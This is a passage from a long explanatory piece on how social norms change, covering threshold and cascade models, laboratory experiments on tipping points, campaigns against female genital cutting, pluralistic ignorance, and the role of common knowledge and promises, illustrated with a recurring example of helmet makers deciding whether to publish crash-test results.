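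The result does not depend on such evenly spaced thresholds. Granovetter considers a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people riot if the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds vary, is just below 12.2, but nearly everyone riots if it is just above. He also imagines drawing crowds of 100 at random from a large city where each threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. In about half of these crowds, at most one person riots, because either nobody has a threshold of 0, or only one person does and nobody has a threshold of 1.

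In an industry where no company publishes its test results, one company starting to publish may therefore be enough to set off a cascade. To tell, we would need to know how many competitors each company is waiting for, and whether those numbers have a gap that would stop the cascade. Knowing how many managers favour publication would not be enough.

### Where thresholds come from

Granovetter takes thresholds as given, but Alger and Bayer (2024), in *Norms and norm change*, derive them from what people want and believe. In their model, *N* people play a public goods game in which each contribution costs the contributor *c* and gives every player, including her, a benefit of *B*. As usual in such games, *B* is smaller than *c* but *NB* is larger.

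People in the model care about their own payoff, but they also have three other concerns. They may dislike giving more than others (the strength of this feeling is *α*) or giving less than others (*β*). They may also have what Alger and Bayer call a Kantian concern (*γ*), which leads them to judge each choice by what would happen if everybody made it. A person contributes if the share of others who contribute is at least

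[(1 + *α*)*c* − *B* − *γ*(*NB* − *c*)] / [(*α* + *β*)*c*].

In a group of ten where *c* is 1, *B* is 0.2, and *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the threshold is 1.3 − *γ*. A person whose *γ* is below 0.3 never contributes, because her threshold is more than 100 per cent. A person whose *γ* is 0.8 contributes if at least half of the others do, and one whose *γ* is 1.3 or more contributes whatever the others do.

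Beliefs also affect thresholds. If the person with a *γ* of 0.8 comes to believe that *B* is 0.25, her threshold falls from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, so she waits for one of the nine others instead of five. In this case, evidence that a practice is more useful than people had thought would improve their opinion of it and reduce the number of others they needed to see adopt it first.

Alger and Bayer start from a group where nobody contributes and suppose that contributing then becomes worthwhile for the group, perhaps because of a new technology. Behavior changes only if some people have a threshold of zero, meaning they will contribute even if nobody else has. Without them, everyone with a Kantian concern may agree that contributing is right while nobody contributes. This result depends on people looking only at what others did in the previous round. A patient helmet maker that expected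 others to follow might go first without any moral concern.

To illustrate the model, Alger and Bayer use estimates of these preferences for 95 participants in an earlier laboratory study. Fairly few are conditional contributors, compared with half in the study by Fischbacher and colleagues. The process settles within two to four rounds in each case they simulate, and some people never start contributing, although they would if enough others did. But the people in the model do not care whether others approve of them, so it describes something simpler than a social norm in Bicchieri's sense.

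### Which expectations change first?

Bicchieri and Mercier write in *Norm and Beliefs* that people will abandon a shared norm only if they believe that others are changing too and that the penalties have changed, since nobody wants to be punished for leaving early. They also say that a few *trendsetters*, who question a norm and behave differently before most others do, can bring about a major change. Their general statement therefore seems to describe conditional followers, because taken literally it would mean that nobody could ever go first. It leaves open why the trendsetters changed.

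Bicchieri and Mercier also explain why Sweden's method would not work for most social norms. When a government announces a change in the traffic rules, each driver trusts the others to obey because all of them want to avoid a collision. A government that bans female genital cutting cannot rely on such trust, because a family that stops may still expect its neighbours to condemn it and to refuse its daughters as wives. The ban is likely to work only if people consider it legitimate, expect the authorities to enforce it, and do not find it too far from their existing norms. Bicchieri and Mercier give examples in which a limited change worked better than a complete one. In Ghana, a moderate law protecting the inheritance rights of women and children was more effective than an earlier, more extreme one. In such cases, trying to change everything at once can make people less likely to believe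 that others will comply.

In a later article, *Norm Change*, Bicchieri and Funcke (2018) give trendsetters a larger role. They say that changing a norm must involve a collective change in both empirical and normative expectations, but they describe this change as gradual. A few people break the norm and accept the consequences. Others notice and slowly begin to revise their beliefs about what people do. Once enough people have abandoned the norm, the rest follow in a cascade, and only then do people stop believing that others think they ought to conform.

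Bicchieri and Funcke model this as a game in which a person's characteristics determine how ready she is to leave the norm. Conforming is worth more to each person when more people conform, so every departure makes the next one a little easier. Similarly, in the table for the nine helmet makers, each switch improved the next maker's position by 1. In this game, however, people differ in how much they are willing to lose.

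The two works differ on which expectations change first. In Bicchieri and Funcke's account, people first see others behaving differently, and the sense of obligation goes last. Bicchieri and Mercier argue that with a practice such as genital cutting, people sometimes cannot change their beliefs about what others will do until they change their beliefs about what others think is right. If families expect to be shunned for stopping, they will not believe a neighbour who promises to stop. Which expectation changes first may depend on the penalty for breaking the norm. A few people can defy it openly if the worst they face is gossip, but if their daughters would be unable to marry, perhaps no one will go first until people have talked and found that others also have doubts.

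### Who is watching whom

Bicchieri and Funcke also ran simulations and found that the network around trendsetters may help or hinder a change. Both can happen with the nine helmet makers. Suppose first that one maker adopts the new test and keeps it whatever happens. If every maker watches all eight competitors, each of the others sees that one in eight has switched. This is less than 3/8, so nobody follows.

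Now suppose the makers form a ring, and each compares itself only with the two makers next to it. Each neighbour of the maker that switched sees that half of its competitors have switched. This is more than 3/8, so both neighbours switch too. Their neighbours then do the same, and after four steps all nine makers have switched because of a single trendsetter.

The ring becomes an obstacle if the new test also costs each maker 1.5 to run. A maker then switches only if more than 9/16 of the competitors it watches have switched, so one out of two is no longer enough. Even if six makers in a row switched together, the makers beside them would not follow, and the two at the ends of the row would want to go back to the old test. If everyone watched everyone, the same six makers would stay with the new test and the other three would follow.

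*Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a computer model in which a new norm competes with an old one. When the new norm is easy to follow and people care little about conforming, it can spread through single contacts, as gossip does. When the norm is burdensome and people are more conformist, they usually adopt it only after seeing several of their contacts do so. Connections between distant parts of the network can help the new norm spread faster, but they can also expose its early adopters to more people who follow the old one.

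Granovetter considers the influence of friends. Suppose a woman will join a riot when half of the crowd has joined, and 48 people out of 100 are rioting. She would hold back if she weighted everyone equally. But if she has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting, and she gives a friend twice the weight of a stranger, she sees the crowd as 52.5 per cent rioters and joins. Friendship does not reliably help a cascade, though. In simulations of the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, adding friendships usually stopped the riot at one person. In the crowd where nobody had a threshold of 1, the number of rioters rarely rose above five or ten.

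### Change by chance

People sometimes break a norm by mistake or to try something new. The economist Peyton Young studied how these chance deviations can add up until enough people have deviated that the rest prefer a new convention. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) summarise a 1996 result that repeated local interactions can entrench or overturn a convention, depending on its early adopters.

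To see how chance could do this, suppose that each of the nine helmet makers uses the wrong test by accident one time in ten, and that a maker that would do equally well with either test keeps its current one. If all nine normally use the old test, four accidents in the same round are enough to make the others switch, which happens about once in 120 rounds. Switching back takes six accidents in the same round, which happens about once in 15,600 rounds. Over a long period, the group would therefore use the new, better test most of the time, although nobody planned the change or persuaded anyone else.

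Granovetter's stalled cascade can also restart by chance, if someone who usually waits for two rioters joins after seeing only one. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups, and so easier to predict.

But chance can take a very long time. If each helmet maker made an accidental choice one time in a hundred, four such choices would coincide only about once in 800,000 rounds. Companies also rarely adopt an expensive practice by accident, so a deliberate minority is likely to matter more. In Shymanski and colleagues' model, such a minority keeps to the new convention and moves around the network, while everyone else copies the local majority. Given enough time, the whole population switched in most of the settings they tried, and it switched faster when the minority moved around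 more. The model shows that gradual change is possible, but it probably makes change look easier than it would be for a social norm, because it has no penalties for deviating and its minority never gives up or goes out of business.

### Does everyone have to switch?

A norm can end in one place while it continues in others. Mackie cites a village in northern Sudan where families switched from infibulation, the most severe form of genital cutting, to a less severe form around 1969. The evidence was a group of infibulated women who had remained unmarried while their younger sisters and cousins, who had undergone the milder operation, found husbands. The families could change without the whole country's agreement, as long as enough possible marriage partners accepted the change.

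Within a group, the holdouts may eventually follow out of self-interest. The last helmet maker to use the old crash test gets nothing from it and would get 5 from the new one. With a public good, the last holdout has the opposite incentive, since it benefits from what the others contribute without contributing itself. Alger and Bayer show that if some people will never contribute, universal contribution cannot be stable, but an outcome in which many people contribute may still be.

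A single holdout may stop many others from adopting a norm or none at all, depending on which actor it is. Suppose ten helmet makers are each willing to publish their results once a certain number of competitors have done so. The first maker needs none, the second needs one, and so on up to the tenth, which needs all nine. If the tenth maker never publishes, the other nine still do. But if the maker that needs three never publishes, only three makers do, because the next one needs four.

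## What have experiments and field studies of norm change found?

Experimenters can lead a group into a norm, give its members a reason to abandon it, and repeat this with dozens of groups to see who switches first, how many follow, and whether people have to switch at the same time. The norms in these experiments are much simpler than real ones and the stakes are low, so the results also need to be checked against real customs. Researchers have examined this closely for female genital cutting.

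### How a quarter of a group changed the rest

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put people recruited online into ten groups of about 20. In each round, the computer paired people at random. Both partners saw the same picture of a face and typed a name for it, and they earned money if the names matched. People saw only what their own partners typed, yet each group settled on a single name.

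The researchers then had confederates, who secretly worked for them, persistently type a different name. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), the researchers assigned participants to groups at random and varied the confederates' share of the group. The confederates consistently overturned the old name when they made up about 25 per cent or more of the group, but it survived when their share was smaller.

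A quarter of the group can be enough because participants never saw the whole group, and a minority of the group can by chance be a majority of someone's recent partners. A participant who earns money by matching should use the new name only if most of her partners do. Suppose a quarter of the group always types the new name, while each of the others starts with the old name and then uses whichever name most of her last five partners typed. At first, each of the others has about a 10 per cent chance that at least three of those five typed the new name, in which case she switches. Each switch makes further switches more likely, and when the calculation is repeated round by round, the new name takes over the whole group. With a minority of 15 per cent, the initial chance is below 3 per cent, and the process stalls when about 6 per cent of the others use the new name.

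Converting people with longer memories would take a larger minority, because long runs of partners using the new name would be rarer than short ones. Centola and colleagues also expect the critical size to vary with the setting, so 25 per cent is not a universal threshold.

Members of the majority in these groups could switch at different times. But the confederates all started together, so the experiment shows that a group can follow a determined bloc but does not show that it would follow a single person.

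A more serious objection is that the participants had no stake in the old convention. They were trying to agree on a name, and any name would do. By contrast, a family that practises genital cutting may believe in it, and a helmet maker that hides its test results profits from doing so. The confederates had nothing to lose either, so the experiment doesn't show whether a minority would have formed without the researchers' help.

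### Stuck with a norm that everyone has come to dislike

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020; journal version 2021) used no confederates in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*. They studied 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, in 54 groups, most with 20 members. Sessions lasted less than 75 minutes, and students earned an average of $36.10, including $10 for turning up.

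In every round, the computer paired the students at random and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more by choosing blue, and every group settled on it. A student whose partner chose the other colour paid a penalty, which was higher when more of the group chose that colour. Anyone who switched from blue early would therefore pay close to the maximum penalty.

Preferences then began to shift. In each round, every student had some chance of becoming someone who earned more from green, and eventually all of them had. The group would now have done better by moving to green. The instructions explained how preferences would change, so students had no reason to think they were alone in preferring green.

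Andreoni and colleagues predicted the outcome with a threshold model. A student leaves blue once the share of others who have left it reaches

½ − ½(1 + *γ*)*b*/*p*,

where *b* is what she gains by choosing the colour she prefers and *p* is the maximum penalty. The remaining term, *γ*, is the number of rounds by which she thinks her own switch will hasten the group's. People with a high *γ* think that they have influence and will move early. Someone who thinks she has none (*γ* = 0) waits until the share reaches ½ − ½*b*/*p*. Andreoni and colleagues call this share the group's *tipping threshold*, because beyond it even people with no hope of influencing others gain by switching.

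In the baseline groups, the tipping threshold was 43 per cent, so *b* was about 14 per cent of *p*. To go first, a student would have had to believe that doing so would bring the change forward by more than six rounds. If *γ* follows a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, as in the main version of the prediction, practically nobody believes that. With a tipping threshold of 30 per cent, a student needs to believe only that going first will save one and a half rounds. About 31 per cent of people believe that, which is enough to pass the threshold, so the rest follow. In the simulations, nearly all groups change if the tipping threshold is below 35 per cent, and the probability of change falls quickly to zero above that.

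They ran nine versions of the experiment, with six groups in each.

| What was different | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Greater benefit from the preferred colour | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students chose the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll on which colour people preferred | 43% | 5 of 6 |
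| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Groups of ten | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early leaders | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

In the baseline, all six groups kept a norm that almost everyone had come to dislike. Andreoni and colleagues report in a summary for the economics website VoxEU that the share choosing green never rose above 20 per cent in these groups. When the benefit was greater or the penalty smaller, students left blue a few at a time until the group reached its threshold, and the others then followed quickly.

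### What helped, and what did not

The students who could set the penalty themselves raised it over time, which made leaving blue more expensive. According to VoxEU, those who still preferred blue set high penalties at first. Those who had come to prefer green then did the same, because they wanted to avoid the losses that come with a partial change. Students were particularly likely to raise the penalty after losing a lot of money through mismatches. Five of the six groups kept the norm.

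The poll took place in round 14, when a clear majority probably preferred green. It only asked people which colour they preferred and changed neither the benefit nor the penalty, but five of six groups abandoned blue. Four of six groups did so when given public information, taken from earlier groups, about which colour most people preferred at each stage. (VoxEU reports ten successes out of twelve combined, but the paper's counts add up to nine.) Students could have worked out much of this information from the instructions. The poll and the public information probably made them more confident that everyone else had noticed too and might act on it.

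Students who saw one another's choices immediately tried to start a change less often than students in the baseline groups. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that would-be leaders quickly saw from this feedback that most people were still choosing blue. Smaller groups changed more often than the baseline groups, since each person makes up a larger part of a small group, but they took so long to change that they earned less on average than the groups in any other version.

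Across all versions, most of the leaders, the people who moved early, would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout, even when the change succeeded. They tended to be more willing to take risks and more averse to conforming, and women were as likely to lead as men. Andreoni and colleagues also tried to encourage leadership by paying the four people who had chosen the final colour for longest. Several leaders emerged in every group, but only three of the six groups changed. The reward gave nothing to people who were slightly less willing to move, who are also needed for a cascade.

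The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups (96 per cent) covered by the first four rows of the table. In the other five versions, the threshold was always 43 per cent and the payoffs alone implied no change, yet 16 of 30 groups changed. Andreoni and colleagues attribute this to higher values of *γ*, which they estimate rose by 345 per cent with the poll and by 39 per cent with instant feedback. The explanation is plausible, but they inferred those beliefs from what people did. To predict whether a real industry would change, researchers would have to measure its members' expectations beforehand.

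The experiment also tests only part of Bicchieri's theory. Andreoni and colleagues adopt her definition and treat the "ought" as satisfied because everyone at first gains when people choose blue. But participants did not reproach one another. The computer deducted the penalty, and a neighbour's disapproval may be harder to predict and slower to fade.

### When people are unsure what others want

The students in San Diego knew how preferences would change, so their groups could not be stuck through ignorance. In *'Everybody's doing it'*, Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2020) also had groups repeatedly choose between two options, one of which had become worse for them, but varied how much people knew about one another's preferences. Bad norms persisted mainly when people were uncertain what others wanted. They also persisted more when people gained more from matching others.

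Their results seem to conflict with the San Diego baseline, where people knew how preferences would change and kept the bad norm anyway. The difference may come from how strong the pressure to conform is. If matching others is moderately important, knowing that they also want to change is enough for people to switch. If a lone deviator loses a lot, she also needs to know what others will do. Even if helmet makers all told one another they would like to publish, each might still wait.

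### Is there a magic number?

Journalists and campaigners often say that 25 per cent of a group can change the rest, and research gives this some support. In *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025) reviewed simulations and empirical studies and found that tipping points averaged 24 per cent in the simulations and 27 per cent in the empirical studies. Tipping was possible within a range of 10 to 43 per cent. They conclude that rapid change is possible in some populations but not inevitable.

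Such figures do not all measure the same thing. For Centola and colleagues, 25 per cent is the size of a minority that will never give up. For Andreoni and colleagues, 35 per cent is a threshold set by the payoffs. If a person who expects to have no influence would need more than 35 per cent of the group to switch before her, the group probably won't change at all. Everall and colleagues define the tipping threshold as the share of adopters when adoption is accelerating fastest. The same group might have a different threshold under each definition.

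Everall and colleagues also restrict their quantitative analysis to cases in which a norm went from a minority to a majority. Their average therefore describes only groups that tipped, and a campaign that has won over a quarter of its group cannot use it to estimate how likely the rest are to follow. The model from Andreoni and colleagues correctly predicts which groups in Centola's experiment would change, which suggests that a model with the right payoffs and beliefs applies across settings better than a percentage does.

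### Why differences between people can stop a cascade

*Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (Berger, Efferson and Vogt 2021) argues that the usual coordination game makes tipping look too easy because it assumes that everyone has the same preferences. As in Granovetter's crowds, the outcome depends on how people's thresholds are distributed.

Berger and colleagues illustrate this with three environmental habits. Switching off the lights in a public bathroom takes almost no effort, so most people have low thresholds. In their example the tipping point is 10 per cent, and if a campaign persuades slightly more people than that, everyone else will eventually follow. Taking glass bottles to a recycling station is more trouble, and they put the tipping point at 50 per cent. Taking an eight-hour train instead of a two-hour flight is a much greater inconvenience, so most people's thresholds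 are high and the tipping point is 90 per cent. A campaign for train travel would have to persuade nine people in ten, and only the remaining one in ten would be left to follow. If enough people will never take the train whatever others do, there is no tipping point.

These percentages illustrate a model and are not measurements. They do fit reviews that Berger and colleagues cite, which found that campaigns change cheap habits more easily than expensive ones such as flying. Berger and colleagues concede that researchers have often tried different kinds of campaign on different habits, which could also explain the pattern.

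When thresholds differ, paying the most reluctant actors to go first can start a cascade that paying the most willing would not. Suppose ten helmet makers will publish results once at least 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 competitors have done so, and a foundation can afford to pay two of them to publish. If it pays the two most willing makers, nobody follows, because the next makers are waiting for three. If it pays the two most reluctant, the two most willing follow. Once those four have published, the makers waiting for three or four do too, and eventually all ten publish.

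Recruiting the people who are easiest to persuade leaves fewer who would follow without being recruited. Berger and colleagues credit this point to the modelling in *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions* (Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, 2020). But recruiting the most reluctant people is risky, since they may refuse the money or take it and do nothing. Berger and colleagues therefore think that choosing people at random may often be a reasonable compromise.

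Telling people the truth about others can also backfire. An employer might announce that 40 of its 100 office workers cycle to work. If 15 of the cyclists cycle only because they thought most of their colleagues did, they will stop. If 5 drivers had thought hardly anyone cycled but are willing to cycle when 40 colleagues do, they will start. The number of cyclists then falls to 30, which may lead more of them to stop. In Berger and colleagues' model, the effect of such information depends first on which of these two groups is larger, and then on everyone else's thresholds.

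Berger and colleagues describe an earlier study by Berger in which cafeterias told customers what share of coffee was sold in reusable mugs. Mug use rose relative to a control group at a cafeteria where it was already fairly high and fell at one where it was low. Berger and colleagues consider this stronger evidence of a backlash than the electricity study by Schultz and colleagues, which had no control group. Without one, a backlash is hard to distinguish from the tendency of households with unusually low use in one period to use more in the next.

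### When a choice stands for a group

People's thresholds for adopting a behavior may depend on who already does it as well as how many do. Berger and colleagues suggest that climate-friendly habits could spread among American Democrats without ever reaching Republicans, because Republicans would see them as Democratic habits.

Ehret and colleagues (2022) tested this idea around the 2020 US elections in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*. Participants earned money by coordinating their choices. After a group had established a norm, the researchers changed the incentives so that the group would do better with a different one. For some groups the options had neutral labels, and for others they carried partisan political images that did not affect earnings.

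The political images had a large effect on behaviour. The neutral groups were slow to form a norm but quickly adopted the new one when the incentives changed. The groups with political images formed a norm quickly but remained in costly disagreement after the incentives changed. Both sets of groups had the same financial reason to coordinate, so a model based only on payoffs would have predicted the same outcome. Companies might show the same resistance to a new test that everyone associates with one company, although the experiment concerned partisan voters, not companies.

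### What raises and lowers thresholds

Most models of cascades assume a set of thresholds, which few researchers have measured. Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues measured them in 399 people online for *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?* (2025). Each participant could take a guaranteed 100 points or adopt a "product", which meant drawing a ball from an urn of 40. A blue ball was worth 300 points and an orange one nothing. Participants stated in advance whether they would adopt if none, one, two, three or all four of their peers did.

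Of the balls that participants could see, 90 per cent were blue for attractive products and 50 per cent for unattractive ones. The researchers also hid the colours of a quarter, half or all of the balls in some urns. These changes made a large difference. The average threshold in the table is the number of peers, out of four, that participants had to see adopt before they adopted too. It excludes participants who never adopted.

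| Product | Average threshold |
|---|---|
| Attractive, nothing hidden | 0.30 |
| Attractive, half of the balls hidden | 1.59 |
| Unattractive, nothing hidden | 1.83 |

With the attractive product, 14 per cent of people made their choice depend on others when they could see all the balls, and 57.6 per cent did when half were hidden. Uncertainty also made people about 4 percentage points more likely to adopt under some condition. They were open to the product but wanted to see others choose it.

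Watching others makes sense when they may know something about the hidden balls, but many people still waited for others before choosing the unattractive product when no balls were hidden and there was nothing to learn. They may have taken comfort in company, or they may have inferred that the number of peers ought to matter because the questions covered zero to four peers, always in ascending order.

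People also differed from one another, whatever the product. Those who thought a good outcome more likely needed to see fewer peers adopt, and more cautious people were less likely to adopt at all. Every product had some people with low thresholds. When Lazzaro and colleagues put the measured thresholds into simulated networks, connections between distant people helped the attractive products spread as long as some balls were visible. These connections didn't help the unattractive products, because too few people adopted them for adoption to spread.

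This experiment concerned products rather than norms, and nobody gained by matching others or risked their disapproval. Still, it suggests that some organisations wait because they do not know how a practice will affect them, and that a trial with favourable results could lower their thresholds without anyone persuading them that the practice is right. A trial showing that publication loses sales would raise their thresholds.

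### The test case: female genital cutting

Researchers can test Mackie's account of genital cutting as a coordination problem. If families cut their daughters chiefly because other families do, and are otherwise much alike, then nearly all families in a community should cut or nearly none should, because a family in the minority would want to join the majority.

Campaigns have drawn on this account. Tostan, an organisation based in Senegal, runs long courses in villages on health, human rights, problem-solving and literacy. Participants pass on what they learn to relatives and to nearby villages, including those their children marry into. In many places the villages then publicly declare that they will abandon female genital cutting. The declaration lets each family see that others intend to stop, which is necessary according to the coordination account.

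*The Effectiveness of a Community-based Education Program on Abandoning Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting in Senegal* (Diop and Askew, 2009) compared villages that took Tostan's course with similar villages that did not. Approval of cutting fell much further among women in the programme, and fewer of them reported that their daughters had been cut. A later evaluation for UNICEF also found less cutting in villages that had made a declaration than in comparison villages, though some cutting continued.

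These evaluations are encouraging but show little about how the change came about. Tostan did not choose the villages by lottery, and those that took part may have been more willing to change. Women had a reason to under-report cutting because Senegal banned it in 1999, and those who had just taken a course against it had another. The course and the declaration also came together, so families may have stopped because they learned about the health risks, and would have done so without a declaration. If declarations had worked exactly as the coordination account says, we would also expect villages that made them to have stopped almost completely.

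Efferson and colleagues (2015) tested the account's prediction directly in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Families there decorate a girl's feet with henna when she is cut, usually around the time she starts school. Because families might not have answered questions about cutting truthfully, the researchers estimated how common it was by recording which new pupils had henna on their feet.

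*Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* reports that rates of cutting varied widely across communities, with no clear gap dividing those where everyone cut from those where no one did. In many places, families who cut their daughters lived alongside families who did not, which would be hard to explain if going against the majority ruined a daughter's prospects.

A supporter of the coordination account could reply that a village is the wrong unit, because families coordinate with the people they marry or whose opinions they value, and these may be relatives who live elsewhere. A village where half of the families practice cutting might contain two networks, one in which nearly all families do it and one in which almost none do. This reply would be stronger if researchers identified the networks first and then found the all-or-nothing pattern in them. Otherwise, supporters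 could explain away any mixed village by assuming it contained more networks.

The communities may also have been partway through a change, in which case a later survey would have found most of them near one extreme. A survey taken at one time can't rule this out. But if change is as rapid once it starts as the account suggests, it would be surprising to find so many of them partway through.

A better reply is that families differ. Suppose that in a village of 100 families, 30 will not cut their daughters whatever others do, 30 always will, and the other 40 would stop once half the village had. Only the first 30 stop, and a visitor sees a mixed community with no sign of coordination. Yet the 40 continue only because too few others have stopped, and all of them would stop if 20 of them could agree to do so together. The Sudanese results are therefore strong evidence against a coordination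 game among identical families, but much weaker evidence against Bicchieri's broader claim that many people's preferences are conditional, because that claim doesn't require people to have similar thresholds.

It also matters whom families are trying to satisfy. In *Dynamics of change in the practice of female genital cutting in Senegambia*, Shell-Duncan and colleagues (2011) found that marriage prospects were not the main reason for the practice in the parts of Senegal and The Gambia they studied. Being cut helped a young woman win acceptance and support from other women, particularly older ones, to whom it signalled respect. A pledge that secured her a husband, like the one against footbinding, would do little for her, because the women she will live among are the ones whose expectations have to change.

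## How can a group arrange to switch together?

In the village described earlier, 40 families would stop cutting their daughters once half of the village had. Twenty of them could end the practice for all 40 by stopping together. But they would first have to discover that they agree, and each would need a reason to believe that the other 19 will keep their word. A survey may be enough to show them that they agree. To trust one another, they may need a public promise or even a contract.

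### Finding out what others think

*Pluralistic ignorance* is a shared mistake about what other people do or think. As Bicchieri and Mercier describe it, each person believes that her attitudes differ from everyone else's, although they all behave alike. She sees her neighbours follow a norm, assumes they approve of it and follows it too, so they wrongly assume that she approves. Bicchieri and Mercier cite studies of prison guards, teachers and gang members who privately thought their group's rules were too strict or wrong, but did not dare question them.

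*Preference falsification* means hiding one's view. Timur Kuran used the idea in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) to explain why support for the communist governments of Eastern Europe collapsed so suddenly in the late 1980s. Ross and Wang (2025) summarise his model in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*. People weigh how voicing an opinion will affect their reputation against the satisfaction of being sincere. They may also gain or lose from the change itself, but one person speaking hardly affects whether it happens. Those who care most about sincerity speak first, and each of them makes speaking a little less damaging to the next person's reputation. Eventually most people do better by saying what they think.

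Pluralistic ignorance and preference falsification often go together. If the managers of all nine helmet makers praise the old crash test in public and despise it in private, each will think the others like it. But either can occur alone. Students may overestimate how much their classmates drink even though nobody is hiding an opinion. Citizens may know that nearly everyone hates the government and still keep quiet because the police arrest critics.

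The students need accurate figures to correct their empirical expectations. Ross and Wang expect such corrections to work slowly, citing a 2018 review that found only gradual declines in binge drinking among American students and in students' beliefs about how common it was. The citizens already know what others think, so they need a safe way to speak, or evidence that critics have become too numerous to punish. A secret ballot can provide both, since nobody can trace a vote but everyone learns the result. Ross and Wang cite survey experiments by Bursztyn and colleagues suggesting that people who had concealed nativist opinions learned from Donald Trump's first election victory that many others shared their views, and felt freer to express them.

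Ross and Wang criticise Bicchieri for using "pluralistic ignorance" to cover both problems. They would keep the term mainly for mistakes about what others do, and they associate preference falsification with beliefs about what others will approve of or punish. Bicchieri holds that people trapped by a norm usually misjudge both what others do and what others approve of, so telling them only what others do will not free them. The distinction is useful for choosing a remedy, but it is hard to apply in advance. Ross and Wang treat a sudden reversal as the sign that people had been hiding their preferences, but Granovetter's crowds also change suddenly without anyone hiding a preference. Comparing an anonymous survey with people's public statements would give better evidence.

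Such a survey is cheap, and Bicchieri and Mercier think it can reach almost any number of people if a trusted source publishes the results. In the San Diego experiment, a poll was enough for five of six groups to abandon a norm they disliked. But a poll can only reveal opposition that exists. Kuran argues that people who keep voicing an opinion they don't hold sometimes come to believe it, and a poll taken after that would strengthen the norm.

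### Why a public announcement does more than private letters

Suppose a trade association finds that seven of the nine helmet makers would like to switch to the new crash test, and tells each maker in a private letter. Every maker now knows the result, but none knows whether the others received a letter. A maker that would switch only if it expected four others to do so may still wait. If the association instead reads out the result at a meeting, it becomes *common knowledge*, which means that every maker knows it, knows that the others know it, knows that they know that it knows, and so on.

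Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr (2023), in *Social Norms and Social Change*, model the difference that this makes. People in their model want to do the right thing but also to behave like others, as many did when deciding whether to wear a mask during the COVID-19 pandemic. What is right has just changed. Everyone knows what was right before, but each person has only her own imprecise impression of what is right now. On average, behaviour then moves by the fraction

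(1 − *w*)*r* / (1 − *wr*)

of the full change, where *w* is the weight people give to conforming and *r* is the reliability of their impressions, both between 0 and 1. If both are one half, the average belief about what is right moves half of the way, but behaviour moves only a third. People stay close to the old standard because they know that everyone else remembers it too. They also expect others to move only a sixth of the way, so they underestimate how much others have already changed.

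Now suppose everyone also gets a report as reliable as her own impression. It could arrive in private letters, each with its own errors, or in a single public broadcast. Either way, the average belief about what is right moves two thirds of the way. The table shows how far behaviour moves in the model.

| Weight on conforming | No report | Private letters | Public broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 60% |
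| 0.8 | 17% | 29% | 55% |

The broadcast affects behaviour more because people can use it to predict what others will do. This advantage is largest among people who care most about conforming, and norms are also hardest to change among them.

However, everyone relies heavily on the broadcast, so any error in it misleads them all in the same direction. In the model, public information is better than private information when the right behaviour changes slowly and people know little about it. Private information is sometimes enough. Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr describe a study by Bursztyn and colleagues in which Saudi men underestimated how many other men found it acceptable for women to work outside the home. After learning the true figure privately, they became much more likely to let their female relatives work.

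Bicchieri and Mercier mention several ways that communities that abandoned genital cutting created common knowledge. Some held public declarations, such as those that followed Tostan's courses. In others, a respected local authority posted a decision, or every household signed a flag. These events can change both empirical and normative expectations, because people see others announce what they will do in front of neighbours who approve.

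Common knowledge helps most when people want to match one another, and much less in a prisoner's dilemma. Two helmet makers might both know that they both think publishing is good, but each would still earn 4 instead of 3 by withholding its results while the other published.

### Talking and promising

Talking helps people cooperate in laboratory versions of this dilemma. Contributions in repeated games usually dwindle, but Bicchieri and Mercier report that when Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) let participants talk first, contributions could stay very high throughout the game. Other experiments suggest that most of this effect comes from promises. A promise changes empirical expectations because most people keep their word, and normative expectations because people expect to be blamed for breaking it.

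Promises worked much less well when the stakes were higher. The two helmet makers' payoffs show why. If both promise to publish, a maker that breaks its promise gains 1, so both will publish if each would lose more than 1 in shame or reputation by breaking its promise. If cheating had a payoff of 6 instead of 4, that loss would have to exceed 3. Public promises are more reliable than private ones because more people will think badly of someone who breaks them.

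The participants in these experiments had no established norm to overcome. Bicchieri and Mercier note that in some cultures, people punish those who contribute a lot to a common pool, because generous contributors put pressure on everyone else. Someone who promises to contribute there would be punished for keeping her promise, so others may not believe her. Promises to stop genital cutting are hard to believe for the same reason, and families that expect others to give in to pressure prepare to do the same. In such cases, normative expectations have to weaken before a promise can change empirical expectations.

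Discussion can weaken these norms, but it can also make things worse. The group may have a second norm against criticising the first, or it may not let some people, often women, speak. If an outsider makes such a group discuss its norm, nobody may dare to object. Each person then thinks everyone but her spoke honestly, and the norm seems to have more support than before.

Tostan's courses avoid this problem by approaching the subject indirectly. Participants first discuss values such as respect for human life, and what these values require in practice, without mentioning genital cutting. They separately learn about the health effects of cutting and can draw the conclusion themselves. Bicchieri and Mercier add that people need to find an alternative practice that serves their values better, and that a group is more likely to regard penalties as fair if it has agreed on them itself. A small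 group's agreement is unstable until others join, so its members have a reason to recruit them.

### "If you have made this same commitment"

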